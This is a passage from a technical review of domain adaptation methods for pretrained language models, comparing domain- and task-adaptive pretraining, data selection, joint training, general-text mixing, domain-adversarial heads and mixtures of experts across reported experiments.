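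The paper's appendix gives scores on the development sets, the held-out examples used for tuning. Two later studies fine-tuned the released DAPT models again. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) covered all eight tasks with five seeds, and *Should We Be Pre-training?* (Dery, Michel and colleagues, 2021) covered three tasks with ten seeds. The table compares the gain from DAPT over unadapted RoBERTa in each set of scores.

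| Task | 2020 test | 2020 development | Xie and colleagues | Dery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | +2.3 | +0.9 | +1.9 | +4.4 |
| RCT | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | |
| ACL-ARC | +12.4 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +6.5 |
| SciERC | +3.5 | +4.6 | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| HyperPartisan | +1.6 | −4.9 | −1.6 | |
| AGNews | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.3 | |
| Helpfulness | +1.4 | +1.0 | +3.1 | |
| IMDB | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 | |
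| Mean of eight | +2.75 | +0.55 | +1.26 | |
| Median of eight | +1.5 | +0.7 | +0.6 | |

The gain on ACL-ARC falls by about half in both reruns, partly because unadapted RoBERTa scored 66 or 67 instead of 63. On HyperPartisan, DAPT did worse than no adaptation in two of the three sets of scores. The best-established gains are on RCT and IMDB. They are under a point, but they appeared every time and are larger than the variation between seeds. Both reruns used the released models, so they repeated the fine-tuning but not the pretraining. DAPT seems to add a point or two on a typical task of this kind, and occasionally much more.

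Chance variation remains a problem in newer work. *BanglishDepYT* (2026) tests DAPT on detecting depression in Bengali social media comments, with 163,217 unlabelled comments for pretraining and 700 labelled ones for fine-tuning. The adapted model scored higher on eight of ten seeds, but if DAPT made no difference, it would still do so on eight or more about one time in eighteen. It led by 3 to 7 points on at least seven seeds, but the unadapted model's score ranged over 8 points from seed to seed, so a comparison using one run of each model could easily have favoured the unadapted one.

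### More labels leave less to gain

DAPT raised the 2020 test scores by an average of 5.0 points on the four tasks with fewer than 5,000 labels and 0.6 points on the four larger tasks. This fits the prediction, but the small tasks are also the noisy ones and include ACL-ARC.

RCT gives a cleaner comparison because the text, the classes and the adapted model are the same in both of its versions. The full task has 180,000 labels, while RCT-500, created by Gururangan and colleagues, keeps 500 of them and treats the remaining sentences as unlabelled. DAPT raised the score from 87.2 to 87.6 with all the labels and from 79.3 to 82.5 with 500, a gain eight times larger. Part of that difference is because the model trained on fewer labels had more errors to remove, but DAPT also removed a larger share of them, 15% with 500 labels against 3% with the full set.

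The prior in the one-weight example behaves the same way. A lab that can afford to label many thousands of texts from the target domain should expect little benefit from DAPT.

### Distance from the pretraining text

Gururangan and colleagues expected larger gains in domains that share less vocabulary with RoBERTa's original corpus, namely the two kinds of scientific paper. The next table shows the average gain in each domain and the masked-prediction loss on held-out text from that domain.

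| Domain | Loss before DAPT | Loss after DAPT | Mean test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 1.32 | 0.99 | 1.4 |
| Computer science papers | 1.63 | 1.34 | 8.0 |
| News | 1.08 | 1.16 | 0.8 |
| Reviews | 2.10 | 1.93 | 0.9 |

A loss of 1.32 means that the model gave the hidden word a probability of about 27% on geometric average, and 0.99 means about 37%. Loss fell most on biomedical and computer science papers, where task performance also improved most. The starting loss predicts task gains less well, since it was highest on reviews, where DAPT helped little. On news the loss rose slightly, as one might expect of a model that had already trained on plenty of news.

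Four domains can't establish much about the effect of distance, especially because the number of labels also varies by domain. Both computer science tasks have small training sets and both review tasks have large ones, so the difference between those two domains could come entirely from the labels. Biomedicine and news each have one small and one large task, so comparing them partly controls for this. Biomedicine gained 2.3 points on its small task and 0.4 on its large one, while news gained 1.6 and 0.0, so biomedicine gained only slightly more than news at similar numbers of labels.

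### Relevant and irrelevant text

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) on a task's own domain beat DAPT on an unrelated domain on all eight tasks, by 3.9 points on average. The amount of training was the same, so this is good evidence that the content of the text matters.

It is less clear whether training on irrelevant text does harm. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that in most settings it does. Their wrong-domain models scored lower than unadapted RoBERTa on five tasks, the same on Helpfulness, and higher on both computer science tasks. Scores fell by 1.1 points on average, but this average combines a 10.2-point drop on HyperPartisan with a mean gain of 0.2 on the other seven tasks. Gururangan and colleagues also found that some domains are similar enough to substitute for each other. Their news model scored 65.5 on Helpfulness and 95.0 on IMDB, about the same as unadapted RoBERTa.

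The 2020 experiment did not include a model trained further on general text. Xie and colleagues added this comparison by training RoBERTa on 25 million random passages from The Pile, a large mixed corpus, using the same amount of computation as DAPT. The average score over the eight tasks rose from 82.2 to 82.6, compared with 83.5 for DAPT. Nearly a third of DAPT's gain in this rerun could therefore come from extra training on any text.

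They also replaced hand-picked corpora with an automatic method. It scores each document in the pool by

$$w = \frac{\hat p(z)}{\hat q(z)}$$

where *z* is the document's counts of words and word pairs, $\hat p$ is how probable those counts are under a simple model of the task's text, and $\hat q$ is how probable they are under a simple model of the pool. Documents with a high *w* are more likely to enter the training set. This method averaged 83.8, slightly better than DAPT, though it needs a separate pretraining run for every task. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on one task after selecting text for another, the worst choice for each task cost 6% of the score on average and 30% on HyperPartisan. Picking the worst choice after seeing the results exaggerates the usual damage.

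Relevance is also hard to judge in advance. *DoMIX* (2025) adapted RoBERTa to six domains and tested each adapted model on every task. The model adapted to a task's own domain did not always perform best. The prediction about irrelevant text is therefore only partly correct. Badly chosen text can hurt but often makes little difference, and labels such as "news" or "reviews" are a rough guide to what will help.

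A similar experiment with TAPT shows that text from another task in the same domain can be less useful than the task's own text. Gururangan and colleagues adapted a model to the text of one task and fine-tuned it on the other task from the same domain. The ChemProt score fell from 82.6 with its own text to 80.4 with text from RCT, which is lower than with no adaptation. The ACL-ARC score fell from 67.4 to 64.1 with text from SciERC. The losses on RCT and SciERC were under a point.

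### Small amounts of well-chosen text

When a task's own text is useful but scarce, researchers can look for more text like it. Gururangan and colleagues used a lightweight model based on word counts to represent a million sentences from the domain as vectors. For each sentence in the task, they retrieved the 50, 150 or 500 nearest neighbours, then ran TAPT on the task's text and the neighbours together. They also tested curated TAPT, which uses unlabelled text that the dataset's creators had collected in the same way as the labelled examples. The table gives the resources each method used and its score on RCT-500.

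| Method | Text | Training steps | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | | | 79.3 |
| TAPT | 80 KB | 200 | 79.8 |
| TAPT with 50 neighbours | 3 MB | 1,100 | 80.8 |
| TAPT with 150 neighbours | 8 MB | 3,200 | 81.2 |
| TAPT with 500 neighbours | 24 MB | 9,000 | 81.7 |
| Curated TAPT | 27 MB | 8,800 | 83.4 |
| DAPT | 47 GB | 12,500 | 82.5 |
| DAPT then TAPT | 47 GB | 12,600 | 83.0 |

Curated task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT) beat domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) with less than a thousandth of the text. Running DAPT before curated TAPT raised the score slightly, to 83.8, about 95% of the score with all 180,000 labels. Curated TAPT saves less computation than storage because it passes over its small corpus many times. TAPT on the task's 500 sentences needs the least computation and is nearly 60 times faster than DAPT, but it gained only half a point.

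Other tasks support these results less clearly. On the ACL-ARC test set, 500 neighbours matched DAPT, at 75.5 against 75.4. But on the development set, text chosen at random from the domain scored 78.7 and 50 nearest neighbours scored 70.1, so the noise is larger than the differences between selection methods. On HyperPartisan, curated TAPT averaged 89.9 with a standard deviation of 9.5, no better than ordinary TAPT. Curated TAPT also requires a pool of text from the same source as the task data, which many users would lack, unlike a shop with an archive of unlabelled book reviews.

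### When the target domain has no labels

All the experiments so far used labels from the target domain for fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether continued pretraining would still help a model fine-tuned on DVD reviews and tested on book reviews. Gururangan and colleagues also did not test an adversarial head or domain-expert classifiers, so their study gives no direct support for preferring continued pretraining to either.

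*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Contextualized Embeddings for Sequence Labeling* (Han and Eisenstein, 2019) tested transfer without labels from the target domain. Its main task was tagging parts of speech in English from the 15th to the 17th centuries, using labels only from 20th-century text. The old texts spell words inconsistently and use forms such as "thee", which a BERT tagger without adaptation got wrong 216 times out of 272.

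BERT was first trained to predict masked words in the historical texts and, where enough was available, an equal amount of unlabelled modern text. It was then fine-tuned on labelled modern text. The masked-word training took 12 hours on one graphics card, and the fine-tuning took 30 minutes.

| Method | All words | Words in the modern training set | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT fine-tuned on modern labels | 85.3% | 90.4% | 71.1% |
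| Masked training first, then the same fine-tuning | 89.8% | 90.8% | 86.8% |
| BERT fine-tuned on historical labels | 98.8% | | |

The improvement came almost entirely from words that the modern labels did not cover. The model learned how these words are used during masked training, and fine-tuning on modern text did not erase this. The result supports the idea that a network can keep what it learned about the target domain in weights that training on the source labels barely changes, whereas the one-weight model would have lost most of it.

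Continued pretraining closed only a third of the gap to a model with historical labels. Many of the remaining errors arise because the two corpora follow different labelling rules, which no amount of unlabelled text could fix. The modern corpus gives "to" its own tag everywhere, while the historical corpus tags it differently in "to go" and "to Italy". The words "to", "all" and "that" account for about 9,200 errors in a test set of 488,000 words. Such disagreements raise the joint error *λ* in the bound on target error.

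Han and Eisenstein also compared their method with an older feature-based technique for unsupervised domain adaptation. With a more detailed set of tags, the older technique reached 77.9%, fine-tuned BERT 78.4% and adapted BERT 82.3%. The older technique did not use a pretrained transformer, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a modern architectural method would have done.

Their second task was to find the names of people, places and other entities in tweets, with labels only from news articles. Masked training on the dataset's own training tweets raised F1 from 57.7 to 58.9, and adding a million more tweets raised it to 60.0. Using the training and test tweets together raised it to 62.8, 1.5 points below a model trained on labelled tweets. The test tweets were about a few specific events, so seeing them taught the model the relevant names. This result suggests that access to the test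 text can matter more than a large supply of similar text. Wright and Augenstein also trained their adversarial heads on the text of their test reviews.

The shop should probably expect less improvement than Han and Eisenstein found, because product reviews are not full of unfamiliar words as both of their targets are. Later results on text with more ordinary vocabulary are mixed. *Does Continued Pretraining on a Learner Corpus Improve Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) continued the pretraining of BERT and RoBERTa on essays by learners of English, then tested transfer between two English exams using small numbers of labelled essays from the new exam. The adapted BERT mostly transferred worse than the original from IELTS to FCE. RoBERTa improved on one error measure and mostly got worse on others. Masked pretraining also did not help on the text datasets of the WILDS benchmark.

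### Predicting words while learning the task

Dery and colleagues questioned whether word prediction should come before fine-tuning at all. Ordinary DAPT and TAPT finish the word prediction first, without any information about whether it is helping with the task. Their alternative trains on both at once by minimising

$$L = w^{*} L_{\text{task}} + \sum_i w_i L_i$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the labels, each $L_i$ is a masked-prediction loss on some body of text, and the weights sum to 1. In the simple version all the weights are equal. In a more elaborate version they change during training: the weight of an objective goes up when its gradient points in a direction that also reduces the task loss on held-out examples.

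The first comparison used only the task's own text, so it set TAPT against joint training on the same material.

| Task | RoBERTa | TAPT | Joint, equal weights | Joint, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-ARC | 66.0 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 70.1 |
| SciERC | 78.0 | 79.5 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| ChemProt | 82.1 | 82.2 | 84.3 | 84.5 |

Joint training with equal weights beat TAPT by 1.3 to 2.7 points. Dery and colleagues tested these differences by shuffling the scores of the ten runs between methods and counting how often the shuffled scores showed a gap as large. This almost never happened on ChemProt, but it happened about 4% of the time on the other two tasks, so the evidence there is weaker.

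Joint training also worked better than DAPT when domain text was scarce. With domain text only ten times the size of the labelled training set, DAPT scored below unadapted RoBERTa on SciERC and ChemProt, while equal-weight joint training on the domain and task text reached 81.0 and 83.8. But DAPT with the full corpus reached 86.5 on ChemProt, well above joint training on the small sample. A separate pretraining phase may still be the better choice for a lab that can obtain billions of words from its domain.

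These experiments had target labels, so they test only indirectly whether word prediction during fine-tuning protects what a model has learned about a target domain. Han and Eisenstein tried alternating between word prediction and task training in their setting and saw no significant improvement. Joint training also combines features of continued pretraining and architectural change. It uses the same text and word-prediction task as continued pretraining, but it adds a term to the objective during fine-tuning, as an adversarial head does.

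### Mixing in general text

The 2020 experiment also shows some forgetting. RoBERTa's masked-prediction loss on general text rose from 1.19 before adaptation to 1.33 after DAPT on news, 1.63 on biomedical papers, 1.82 on computer science papers and 2.07 on reviews. Gururangan and colleagues fine-tuned each model for a single task, so the forgetting did not matter to them.

Continued pretraining can greatly weaken a model whose usefulness depends on its earlier training. *FormBench* (2026) tested domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) on models for searching patents, several of which already worked as search models. Pretraining on 50 million tokens brought no benefit. With 800 million tokens, one model's score for ranking relevant patents fell from 0.147 to 0.008, on a scale from 0 to 1. Further training on the search task recovered most of the loss, but the model did no better than it would have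 without DAPT.

One precaution is to keep some general text in the training mixture. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, compared this with a complete switch to specialised text. "Midtraining" is their term for a phase between general pretraining and fine-tuning that mixes the two kinds of text. They trained small models on 128 billion tokens, mostly from web pages. Some models received a mixture with 20% code or 12% mathematics, while others switched late in training to code or mathematics alone. They then fine-tuned the models on Python functions or school mathematics problems. The table shows the loss after fine-tuning, averaged over five seeds (lower is better).

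| Model and task | Task loss: web only | Task loss: mixture | Task loss: full switch | Web loss: mixture | Web loss: full switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M parameters, code | 2.656 | 2.504 | 2.530 | 6.032 | 6.109 |
| 70M parameters, mathematics | 1.384 | 1.339 | 1.383 | 6.358 | 6.376 |
| 160M parameters, code | 2.314 | 2.134 | 2.219 | 5.079 | 5.369 |
| 160M parameters, mathematics | 1.163 | 1.114 | 1.159 | 5.230 | 5.326 |

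The mixture did better in every comparison, both on the task and on web text. For mathematics, the full switch was hardly better than no specialised text. But the two groups also differ in timing. The code mixture began after 12.6 billion tokens and the switch to code after 83 billion, so starting earlier could explain some of the mixture's advantage. If both phases ran to the end, the mixture contained about 23 billion tokens of code and the switch about 45 billion, so the amount of code does not explain the advantage.

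Liu and colleagues partly separated the effects of timing and mixture by varying the starting point and the share of code independently. An 80% share of code gave the best result on code when training on it started early, but did much worse than a 10% share when it started at 105 billion tokens. General text therefore seems most valuable when adaptation comes late, as it usually does for anyone who downloads a finished model. These models were hundreds of times smaller than the large models people now adapt, and a cleaner design would use the same starting point and total number of training tokens for every mixture. *Replay on Demand* (2026) keeps the total number of tokens equal while comparing shares of general text from zero to about 50% for legal text and from zero to about 65% for German.

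Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a bound on forgetting during fine-tuning, measured as the rise in loss on general text:

$$\text{forgetting} \le \eta\Big[C\,(s - s_{\min}) - \sum_{k} g_k \cdot h_k\Big]$$

Here *η* is the step size, *C* is a limit on how sharply the general loss can curve, and $g_k$ and $h_k$ are the gradients of the general loss and the task loss at step *k*. The bound rises when the two gradients point in opposite directions, because their products are then negative. It also rises with the gap between *s*, the task loss at the start of fine-tuning, and $s_{\min}$, the lowest possible task loss. A model that starts closer to the task needs to change less, so it has less opportunity to forget. This extends the argument for a better prior to forgetting. The bound assumes smooth losses and plain gradient descent, so it is a plausible explanation but does not predict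 how much a real model will forget.

If an early start helps, the best time to add domain text may be during the original pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tests this with a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 200 billion tokens. It uses three specialised corpora of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs. One version of the model was trained on the specialised text only at the end, in a phase the paper calls finetuning, though it resembles continued pretraining because it uses a domain corpus. Another version was trained on the same text both at the end and repeatedly throughout pretraining, where it made up as much as 5% of the tokens.

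Early mixing lowered the final loss on held-out domain text by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for proofs and 2.0% for music. These reductions are small, but the model with early mixing needed 1.4 to 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens to match the best loss of the model without it. Adding general text to the final phase did not close the gap. The paper attributes the benefit mainly to less overfitting. In the final phase, test loss began to rise after about five passes over the domain text. During pretraining, when the domain text was mixed with general text, a model could see it more than 30 times and still learn from it.

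*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) argues that, for some tasks, a model does not need to see the relevant data in pretraining if later training is done well. This matters to most users because they cannot repeat the original pretraining.

A modest share of general text may be enough to preserve general abilities. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) used 20% general text while training on up to 65 billion new tokens, and no group of general benchmarks changed by more than 1.2 points. Raising the share to 40% brought no clear benefit. A low learning rate, which makes each step change the weights less, gave smaller gains on the new material. In another run, a high rate cut the score on a mathematics benchmark from 79.7 to 61.7 despite the general text.

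The learning rate also complicates the choice of baseline. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining, and this last phase can improve a model by itself. *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026) therefore starts from a checkpoint saved before that phase and uses the same checkpoint as its main baseline. The finished public model would have been a poor comparison because it had extra training on general text that the climate models lacked.

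## Experiments on adversarial heads and domain-expert classifiers

Adversarial heads and domain-expert classifiers both improved the classification of product reviews before pretrained transformers became standard. When Wright and Augenstein applied the two methods to a transformer, adversarial heads produced no overall improvement, and domain experts produced a small one but required four to five times as many parameters. Wright and Augenstein suggest, partly because of these results, that pretraining suits transformers better.

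### One training step with an adversarial head

The standard recipe comes from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. Their network puts two classifiers on one encoder. The task head predicts sentiment and trains on labelled source text only, while the adversarial head, or domain head, trains on text from both domains. Each step updates all three sets of weights:

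$$\begin{aligned}
\theta_f &\leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta_f} - \mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial \theta_f}\right)\\
\theta_y &\leftarrow \theta_y - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta_y}\\
\theta_d &\leftarrow \theta_d - \eta\mu\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial \theta_d}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ are the weights of the encoder, the task head and the domain head, *η* is the step size, and *μ* is the strength of the domain term. The minus sign inside the brackets makes the encoder increase the domain loss. With a plus sign, the encoder would learn features that separate the domains.

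Standard software only updates weights to lower a loss, so Ganin and colleagues put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain head. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass. An earlier version of the method, described in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), multiplies the gradient by −*μ* instead.

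Suppose the encoder gives each review a single feature *f*, which is 1 for a positive DVD review and −1 for an unlabelled book review. The task head computes the probability of "positive" as σ(0.5*f*), where σ is the logistic function, so the DVD review gets 62%. The domain head computes the probability of "DVD" as σ(*f*), which gives 73% for the DVD review and 27% for the book review. The table shows one step with *η* = *μ* = 1, treating the features as if training could move them directly.

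| Review | Feature before | Change from task loss | Change from reversed domain loss | Feature after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | 1 | +0.19 | −0.27 | 0.92 |
| Book | −1 | 0 | +0.27 | −0.73 |

The gap between the two reviews shrinks from 2 to 1.65. The feature carries information about both sentiment and domain, and on the DVD review the domain term outweighs the task term. The task head's weight grows from 0.5 to 0.88 in the same step, so the probability of "positive" still rises, to 69%. The domain head's weight also grows, from 1 to 1.54, and the probability it assigns to the DVD review's correct domain rises from 73% to 80%. The domain head is therefore better at identifying the domain after one step, and any invariance has to come from many steps of adversarial training.

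In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues raised the strength *μ* gradually from 0 to 1 because the domain head's signal is unreliable early in training. For reviews, they chose *μ* without target labels. They trained a classifier on the source, used it to label the target text, trained a second classifier on those predicted labels, and measured how well the second one recovered the true source labels.

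### What the head added before transformers

The method worked well on images. In four transfers between sets of digits or traffic signs, it closed 43% to 80% of the accuracy gap between a network trained on source labels and one trained on target labels. It failed on a fifth transfer, from plain handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, where accuracy stayed at about 25%.

The gains on text were much smaller. Ganin and colleagues tested all twelve source-target pairs of the four Amazon product categories, using a network with one hidden layer and word counts as input. Accuracy averaged 76.1% without the adversarial head and 76.3% with it. They then repeated the test on features from a denoising autoencoder, a model that learns from unlabelled source and target reviews by reconstructing each review's word counts after about half are randomly deleted. With these features, accuracy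 rose to 80.3% without the adversarial head and 81.3% with it.

This denoising step is an early relative of masked language modelling. On these reviews it raised target-domain accuracy by about 4 points, while the adversarial head added between 0.2 and 1.0. Denoising also increased the proxy A-distance, meaning that the domains became easier to tell apart. This fits the account of transfer without invariance but not an account based only on invariance. However, adding the adversarial head to denoising lowered the distance again and raised accuracy by another point, so hiding the domain seems to have helped here too.

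### Weighting experts by distance

Guo, Shah and Barzilay (2018), in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation with Mixture of Experts*, kept a separate classifier for each source domain on top of a shared encoder. They reasoned that each target review should get its own weights over the classifiers, because different reviews resemble different sources. For example, a kitchen review may concern a cookbook or an electronic gadget.

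To set the weights, they measure how far a review *x* lies from a set of reviews *S*:

$$d(x,S)=\sqrt{(E(x)-m_S)^{\top}M_S\,(E(x)-m_S)}$$

where *E*(*x*) is the encoded review, $m_S$ is the average encoding of the set, and $M_S$ is a learned matrix that makes some directions count more than others. Closeness to a whole domain would be a poor guide to confidence here. When half of a domain's reviews are positive, its average lies near the border between positive and negative, where its classifier is least certain. Guo and colleagues therefore measure the distances to its positive and negative reviews separately and take the difference:

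$$c_k(x)=\left|\,d(x,S_k^{+})-d(x,S_k^{-})\right|,\qquad \alpha_k(x)=\frac{e^{c_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{c_j(x)}}$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is classifier *k*'s share of the final prediction. Suppose a kitchen review complains about a charger. The review lies at distance 3 from the positive electronics reviews and 1 from the negative ones, so *c* = 2. If *c* is 0.5 for books and 0.2 for DVDs, the electronics classifier gets 72% of the weight, books 16% and DVDs 12%.

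There are no kitchen labels for learning these distances, so training uses each source domain in turn as a mock target. When DVDs are the mock target, the book and electronics classifiers predict the sentiment of DVD reviews, the distances weight their predictions, and the combined prediction is compared with the DVD labels. The error updates the encoder and the distances. Each classifier also trains on its own domain's labels. Another loss term favours weights concentrated on a few sources, and removing it lowered scores by up to 1.9 points.

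An optional term uses unlabelled target text to pull the average features of source and target together. It is a simpler substitute for an adversarial head because it doesn't require training a domain classifier. The table shows accuracy with and without this term. The "best single source" column assumes the best source is already known.

| Task and encoder | Unlabelled target text | Best single source | One model on pooled sources | Mixture |
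|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, word counts | No | 82.25 | 83.18 | 84.34 |
| Amazon reviews, word counts | Yes | 84.03 | 84.27 | 84.83 |
| Amazon reviews, convolutional | No | 86.58 | 87.94 | 88.76 |
| Amazon reviews, convolutional | Yes | 87.93 | 88.66 | 88.86 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | No | 88.15 | 88.76 | 90.22 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Yes | 88.42 | 89.05 | 90.11 |

On reviews, the mixture beat a single pooled model by about a point without target text, and by 0.6 and 0.2 points with it. Its advantage was larger on tagging, but one of the three sources there was Twitter, which is very unlike the target texts. A pooled model trained without Twitter reached 89.83, so about three quarters of the mixture's tagging advantage came from avoiding the harm from tweets. Twitter's learned weight in the mixture was only 5% or 6%.

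This fits the prediction that learned weights help when some sources are clearly closer to the target than others. The evidence is incomplete because the comparison does not include an unweighted average of the experts.

### DistilBERT on reviews and rumours

Wright and Augenstein replaced these small networks with DistilBERT. They used the Amazon reviews and PHEME, a collection of 5,802 tweets, 1,972 of them rumours, about five news events: the Charlie Hebdo attack, the unrest in Ferguson, the Germanwings crash, the Ottawa shooting and the Sydney siege. They held out each product category and each news event in turn, and averaged the scores over five random seeds.

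They attached the adversarial head either to the sixth and last layer or to the third. For the experts they tried several ways of training and weighting:

- Separate training fine-tunes each expert on its own domain. The predictions then get equal weights, or fixed weights chosen by random search on validation data.
- Joint training adapts the mock-target procedure of Guo and colleagues. Half of the loss comes from an expert's predictions on its own domain, and half from the combined predictions of the other models on that domain.
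- The attention method learns weights for each text by comparing the shared model's representation of it with each expert's.
- The domain-classifier method weights each expert by the estimated probability that the text came from its domain, and leaves out the shared model.

| Model | Sentiment accuracy | Rumour F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single DistilBERT on pooled sources | 89.5 | 62.3 |
| With adversarial head, layer 6 | 89.3 | 61.4 |
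| With adversarial head, layer 3 | 89.6 | 61.7 |
| Separate experts, plain average | 90.0 | 62.2 |
| Separate experts, tuned fixed weights | 90.0 | 61.9 |
| Joint experts, plain average | 89.9 | 64.1 |
| Joint experts, attention | 89.6 | 62.2 |
| Attention and adversarial head, layer 6 | 88.9 | 61.8 |
| Attention and adversarial head, layer 3 | 89.2 | 61.8 |
| Experts weighted by domain classifier | 88.8 | 63.8 |

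The single DistilBERT already scored higher than the 88.9% reached by Guo and colleagues' convolutional mixture of experts. On these reviews, general pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning therefore worked slightly better than adding experts, learned distances and feature matching to a network without pretraining.

The adversarial heads changed sentiment accuracy by −0.2 and +0.1 points and rumour F1 by −0.9 and −0.6. Adding them to the attention model lowered both scores. With BERT in place of DistilBERT, the heads again lowered scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points. The theory predicts that invariance should do the most harm where class proportions vary, and the losses were slightly larger on rumours than on the balanced reviews. The differences are too small to be strong evidence, especially since the paper doesn't report the spread between seeds.

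Wright and Augenstein plotted representations of kitchen reviews and of tweets about the Sydney siege to see how an adversarial head changed them. The domains mixed somewhat more with the head, most visibly for the tweets, but the score on the tweets fell slightly. This matches the prediction that an adversarial head can make features more invariant across domains without improving accuracy. However, two plots are a rougher check of invariance than a measured proxy A-distance.

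The adversarial heads may also have been too weak for a fair test. Wright and Augenstein followed earlier work in setting the strength of the domain term to 0.003, while Ganin and colleagues most often chose about 0.31 in their experiments on reviews. The networks and losses differ, so the two numbers are not on exactly the same scale, but the difference is about a hundredfold, and it remains unclear whether a stronger head would have helped or done more harm.

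The gains from experts depend on the task. On sentiment, averaging separately trained experts raised accuracy from 89.5% to 90.0%, or about 40 fewer mistakes in 8,000 reviews. The same procedure brought no gain on rumours. Only joint training reached the score of 64.1, improving results on all five events by 0.7 to 2.6 points. In joint training, an expert also learns from labels outside its own domain, so the models that did best on rumours were less specialised than the word "expert" suggests.

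### Why learned weights lost to a plain average

Wright and Augenstein explain the poor showing of learned weights by the experts' similarity. They measured agreement among the sentiment experts with Krippendorff's alpha, defined as

$$\alpha_K = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is how often the experts disagree and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two experts each call half of the reviews positive, chance disagreement is 50%, so experts that disagree on 5% of reviews have an alpha of 0.9.

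The DistilBERT experts agreed with one another much more than convolutional experts trained on the same data. When three experts give a review probabilities of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.91, every weighted average lies between 0.88 and 0.91, so the choice of weights doesn't change the answer. The weights matter only when the experts disagree, which happened on few reviews. The suggested explanation is that all the experts start from the same pretrained parameters and fine-tuning changes these little, so the classifiers end up alike.

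However, part of the difference comes from accuracy alone, because more accurate classifiers agree more often even if they start from different weights. The convolutional model scored about 79%. On balanced reviews, two classifiers with independent errors have an alpha of about 0.34 if each is right 79% of the time, and 0.64 if each is right 90% of the time.

High agreement explains why no combination could gain much, but not why learned weights did worse than equal ones. On sentiment, the domain-classifier method scored 88.8%, below even the single model. It lacked the shared copy trained on all the sources, which may account for much of the loss. The attention method had to learn its weights from only three source domains. Any error in those weights lowers accuracy, and the possible gain from learning them is small.

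The results for rumours are less clear. The domain-classifier method averaged 63.8, close to the best average, but nearly all of its gain came from one event. It scored 70.8 on the Ottawa shooting, against 61.0 for the single model, but scored lower than the single model on three of the other four events. The Ottawa tweets may have been unusually similar to those about another armed attack, in which case learned weights should help. Scores on the Ottawa tweets also varied widely, from 59.3 to 70.8 across the ten models.

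### Experts or just more parameters?

An average of four or five networks usually beats a single network, even when they train on the same data and differ only in random seed. Showing that domain structure is useful would require the domain experts to beat an equally large ensemble of models trained on the pooled sources. Wright and Augenstein did not run that comparison. The half-point gain on sentiment is small enough to have come from averaging alone.

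A single larger model is an alternative to an ensemble of smaller ones. BERT, with about 110 million parameters, scored 91.0% on sentiment, averaged over three seeds, a full point above any of the DistilBERT ensembles, which have 268 million. On rumours, its three-seed average was 63.3, better than the single DistilBERT but below the 64.1 of the jointly trained experts. For reviews, better general pretraining therefore gave higher accuracy with fewer parameters than adding experts did. This loosely supports the remark about a better prior, although the comparison doesn't test continued pretraining on text from the target domain.

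The room for improvement also differed greatly between the two tasks. On held-out validation data, the single DistilBERT scored 91.7% for sentiment, about 2 points more than on the unseen product category. For rumours, its F1 was 82.4 on validation data and 62.3 on the unseen event. Some of that 20-point drop may reflect near-duplicate tweets within an event, which make the validation data easy. Even so, the best expert model recovered less than 2 points of it.

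*PADA* (2021) repeated the rumour experiment and compared the methods using T5, a transformer with 220 million parameters. It added two tasks, language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) and aspect prediction (marking the words in a review that name what it is about). The models saw no text from the target domain, so the adversarial head could only make the source domains harder to tell apart. All figures are F1 scores averaged over target domains.

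| Model | Rumours | Language inference | Aspect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT experts, plain average | 62.4 | 67.1 | |
| T5 experts, plain average | 63.9 | 76.5 | 33.3 |
| T5 with adversarial head | 64.7 | 72.4 | 33.2 |
| Single T5 on pooled sources | 65.8 | 78.3 | 38.7 |
| PADA | 69.3 | 79.6 | 47.5 |

The rerun of the DistilBERT experts agrees fairly well with the original, in which Wright and Augenstein's jointly trained experts score 63.0 when averaged over events in the same way. But with T5, a single model trained on the pooled data beat the average of the experts on all three tasks, with a fraction of their parameters. Each expert had only its own domain's labels, between 375 and 1,663 tweets for rumours, and the harm from having less data seems to have outweighed the benefit of specialisation. This is stronger evidence against experts than anything in the 2020 experiment,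 where the average always included a model trained on the pooled data.

PADA changes how the model is trained, and it did help. It teaches a single T5 to write a short prompt for each text, made up of a domain name and a few related words, and then to classify the text with the prompt placed before it. For a tweet about the Charlie Hebdo attack, it might write "Ottawa Shooting" followed by "french, attack, shootings". On rumours this gained 3.5 points over plain T5, while prompts made of words picked at random from the tweet gained nothing. PADA also beat the pooled T5 everywhere except on a few individual domains. Changes to the architecture or the objective therefore shouldn't be ruled out in general, even when there is no extra text from the target domain.

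### Clinical negation

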